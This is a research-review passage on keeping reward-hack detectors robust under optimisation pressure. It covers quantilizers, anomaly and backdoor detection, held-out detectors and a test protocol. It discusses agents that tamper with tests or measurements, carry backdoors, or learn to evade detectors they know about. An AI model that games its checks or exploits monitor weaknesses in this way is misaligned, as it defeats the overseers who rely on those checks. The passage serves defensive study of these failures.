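### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that does not require knowing the correlation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this proposal, the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

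A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted reference policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that policy's. If the reference policy uses a hack that the detector misses in 0.02 per cent of runs, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 uses it in at most 0.2 per cent, and one with *q* = 0.01 in at most 2 per cent. This holds even if nobody knows the hack exists. Taking the best of *n* sampled runs has a similar guarantee, with *n* in place of 1/*q*. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

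A quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/*q* − 1 from its reference, so we can compare the two guarantees. Suppose we treat a whole run as one action, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and *r* is 0.8. With *q* = 0.2, the divergence is 4, the average proxy gain is 1.40, and the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.25. With *q* = 0.1, the divergence is 9, the proxy gain is 1.75, and the bound falls just below zero. The quantilizer's own guarantee still holds, but it only limits how much harm can grow and does not ensure any improvement.

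MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the reference distribution. Repetition weakens the guarantee because the increases in likelihood allowed at each step multiply. With *q* = 0.5, an agent can at most double the likelihood of an action at each step, but if it quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely as in the reference distribution.

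*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe without inspecting each apple. The paper leaves open where a trusted distribution should come from. For coding agents, reviewers could build one from the past runs they accept, but if they overlook a hack often enough, it becomes common among those runs and sampling from them is no longer safe.

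### The cost in lost improvement

Limiting how far a policy can depart from the trusted policy also limits how much it can improve on it. The results in *Correlated Proxies* show how much this effect varies. The limited policies below use whichever chi-squared occupancy penalty worked better, at its best weight.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Limited policy | Policy trained on the true reward | Share of the possible gain |
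|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,150 | −930 | 84% |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −47,600 | −43,400 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −10.68 | −2.65 | 16% |

In the pandemic environment, the limit prevented the severe hacking that occurred without it, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement. Without the true reward, developers could not tell whether a limit was preventing a sixth of the possible improvement or five-sixths.

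Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects a general limit on the amount of optimisation because the expected loss of performance is too large for the safety gained. The plan also describes a narrower limit, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves, avoided multi-step reward hacks.

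Opryshko and colleagues give a guarantee that needs no trusted policy. If their method's estimate of a policy's true return is never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. The agent can therefore move a long way from where it started. But the estimate has to stay accurate for the policies the agent could learn, so the robustness requirement now applies to the estimate instead of the detector.

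### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid this trade-off by examining why a model produced an output. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons", compared with a reference set. An original algorithm and a tampered test can both lead to a pass that is unlike anything in the reference set, but only the algorithm passes because the code works. A detector that could pick up that difference would let novel honest work through.

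Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the problem using a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look the same, so a detector could distinguish the cases only by the computation behind them.

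*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test for language models. Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The paper introduced four text datasets in which a detector learns from trusted examples, where the measurements are correct, and then has to recognise false measurements in other examples. It left training a policy to future work, so the original benchmark is static.

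In early work on a related task, EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple anomaly detector separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was partly recognising the name. When they used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names and harder questions that had not appeared in the trusted data, detection got worse on most tasks.

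They tested many detectors on two models, with these average AUROCs:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked for every model and task. On the population questions, detection was good for one model and at chance for the other, although both had learned the two ways of answering. The balance of true and false answers shifted sharply between the easy and hard population questions, but both models faced the same shift, so it can't alone explain the difference. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful where the stakes are low. They also note that results were worse on the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

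A 2026 method avoids comparing activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for an output:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted example, and its loss on the output it originally gave to the new input.
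3. Calculate how strongly the losses rise and fall together.
4. Flag the output if the average correlation is low.

Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted repair by 2, −1, 1 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new repair by 4, −2, 2 and −4, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both repairs depend on the same parts of the model. If they instead alter it by 1, −1, −1 and 1, the correlation is 0.

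Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. On language models it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, including in models altered to evade detectors that read activations. This is good evidence that a new kind of detector can work on models altered to evade an older kind, but not that the method would work on models altered to evade it specifically.

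Reward hacks may also be harder to detect than backdoors. Keenan and colleagues say they succeeded because a backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so it depends on directions in the weights that normal behaviour hardly uses. A coding agent that writes special cases for the test inputs may rely on the same programming skills as honest work, in which case its losses could move with those of the trusted examples.

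### What theory allows

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a backdoor at the moment it acts. They define a game:

1. An attacker chooses a normal function, which answers yes or no to each input, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the normal one on at most a share ε of inputs.
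4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on the fraction ε of inputs that the backdoor affects and on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs to which it can assign every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, and never falls below one half. If *d* is 1,000, the defender can almost always detect a backdoor that affects one input in a million, but may do no better than chance against one that affects one in a thousand.

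The winning method learns new copies of the function from small samples of its answers. The samples usually exclude the few altered inputs, so the copies tend to give the normal answer on those inputs. If most of the copies give a different answer from the original function on an input, the defender flags it.

This method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing for a class as rich as the functions computed by circuits of moderate size. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, under which an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently find the altered part. A detector can therefore fail even when it has a complete description of the model.

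For simpler functions, examining the mechanism works very well. A decision tree routes each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf. A backdoor that affects few inputs must involve a deep leaf, and only about one random input in a million reaches a given leaf at depth 20. The defender checks how deep the input went, which takes no longer than running the tree.

This kind of check can fail on logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that each basic operation receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. Checking the operations one by one therefore reveals nothing unusual. But an equivalent formula has a part that is active only for an extremely rare input. Whether a mechanism counts as unusual thus depends on how the computation is written, much as Le Lan and Dinh found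 that whether an observation counts as unusual depends on how the data are recorded.

Neither the positive nor the negative results settle whether detection works for trained agents. In the game, the attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, and detection becomes impossible without that restriction. Training is not restricted in this way when it produces a hack. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, and developers have the whole training history, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender receives some of that history.

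### Keeping a detector out of training

A detector faces less optimisation pressure if developers use it only to check the finished agent. The agent then gets no reward for avoiding flags and cannot discover the detector's weaknesses by trial and error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of exploitation as low to medium for tools used this way, and as high for models that supply the training reward. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement.

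Retraining until an agent passes a held-out detector restores some of the optimisation pressure against that detector. Suppose an unacceptable agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If every attempt produces an unacceptable agent, there is a 51 per cent chance that one passes within 14 attempts. Reducing the 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers this to 1.4 per cent. Errors shared by all the attempts would change these figures, but developers should still limit how often they use a held-out detector, record each use, and replace the detector when they reach the limit.

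The held-out detector also has to work differently from the detectors used in training, since Wong and colleagues' judges lost accuracy together. Johnston and colleagues provide a way to measure how different two detectors are, by correlating where they succeed and fail. The correlation was 0.97 between two detectors that used activations, but only 0.60 between an activation detector and one that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection, so their difference is more useful for checking one against the other.

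The drawback of holding a detector out of training is that developers cannot use its verdicts to directly train the agent to stop hacking. When the detector flags a run, they can still look for the loophole and close it, which does not reward the agent for evading detection. An agent that reasons about being monitored could still try to avoid a detector it has read about, so details of the detector should also stay out of its training data. Random audits work in a similar way when the agent cannot tell which runs people will check.

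### A test protocol

A useful test of robustness would measure the detector under the pressure it will face:

1. State the pressure in advance, including the number of runs sampled, the size of the penalty, any limit on divergence, and what the agent knows about the detector.
2. Train agents with the detector's verdict in the reward, and train others without a detector to confirm that hacking pays in that environment.
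3. Label the runs by a method that does not use the detector, such as hidden tests or close human review.
4. Report recall at several points during training, with the false-positive rate and the agent's honest performance at the same points.
5. Include kinds of hack that the detector's developers have never seen.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average.

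If the detector will be used only as a final check, the test should copy that use instead, including the number of times developers may retrain and try again.

Recall should be reported at several levels of optimisation pressure because the ranking of two detectors can reverse as pressure increases. Suppose detector A starts with 95 per cent recall and falls to 30 per cent after 100,000 sampled answers, while detector B starts at 80 per cent and falls to 70. A is the better choice for screening a few finished runs, and B for a long training run. AUROC alone is not enough for either purpose. Tramèr could not derive a useful bound on worst-case error from papers that reported only AUROC, because the bound required false-positive and false-negative rates at the same threshold.

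Successful training may leave few hacks for measuring a detector's recall. Testers therefore need a separate collection of hacks, and should run the detector on it throughout training. If the detector reads activations, they need to run those hacks through the current version of the agent each time. Wong and colleagues used this method to discover that a probe had lost recall in a run without any hacking.

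The fresh hacks should come from people who did not build the detector. Otherwise the test may contain only hacks that the detector's developers had already thought of. Once the developers have used the fresh hacks to improve the detector, they need new ones for the next test.

The number of seeds determines how strong a claim the results can support. If the detector does not fail in any of the ten runs, a failure rate as high as 26 per cent is still compatible with the results at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 10 per cent takes 29 runs without a failure, and above 5 per cent takes 59. The same arithmetic applies to recall, so a detector has to catch 59 independent hacks in a row before testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of hacks of that kind.
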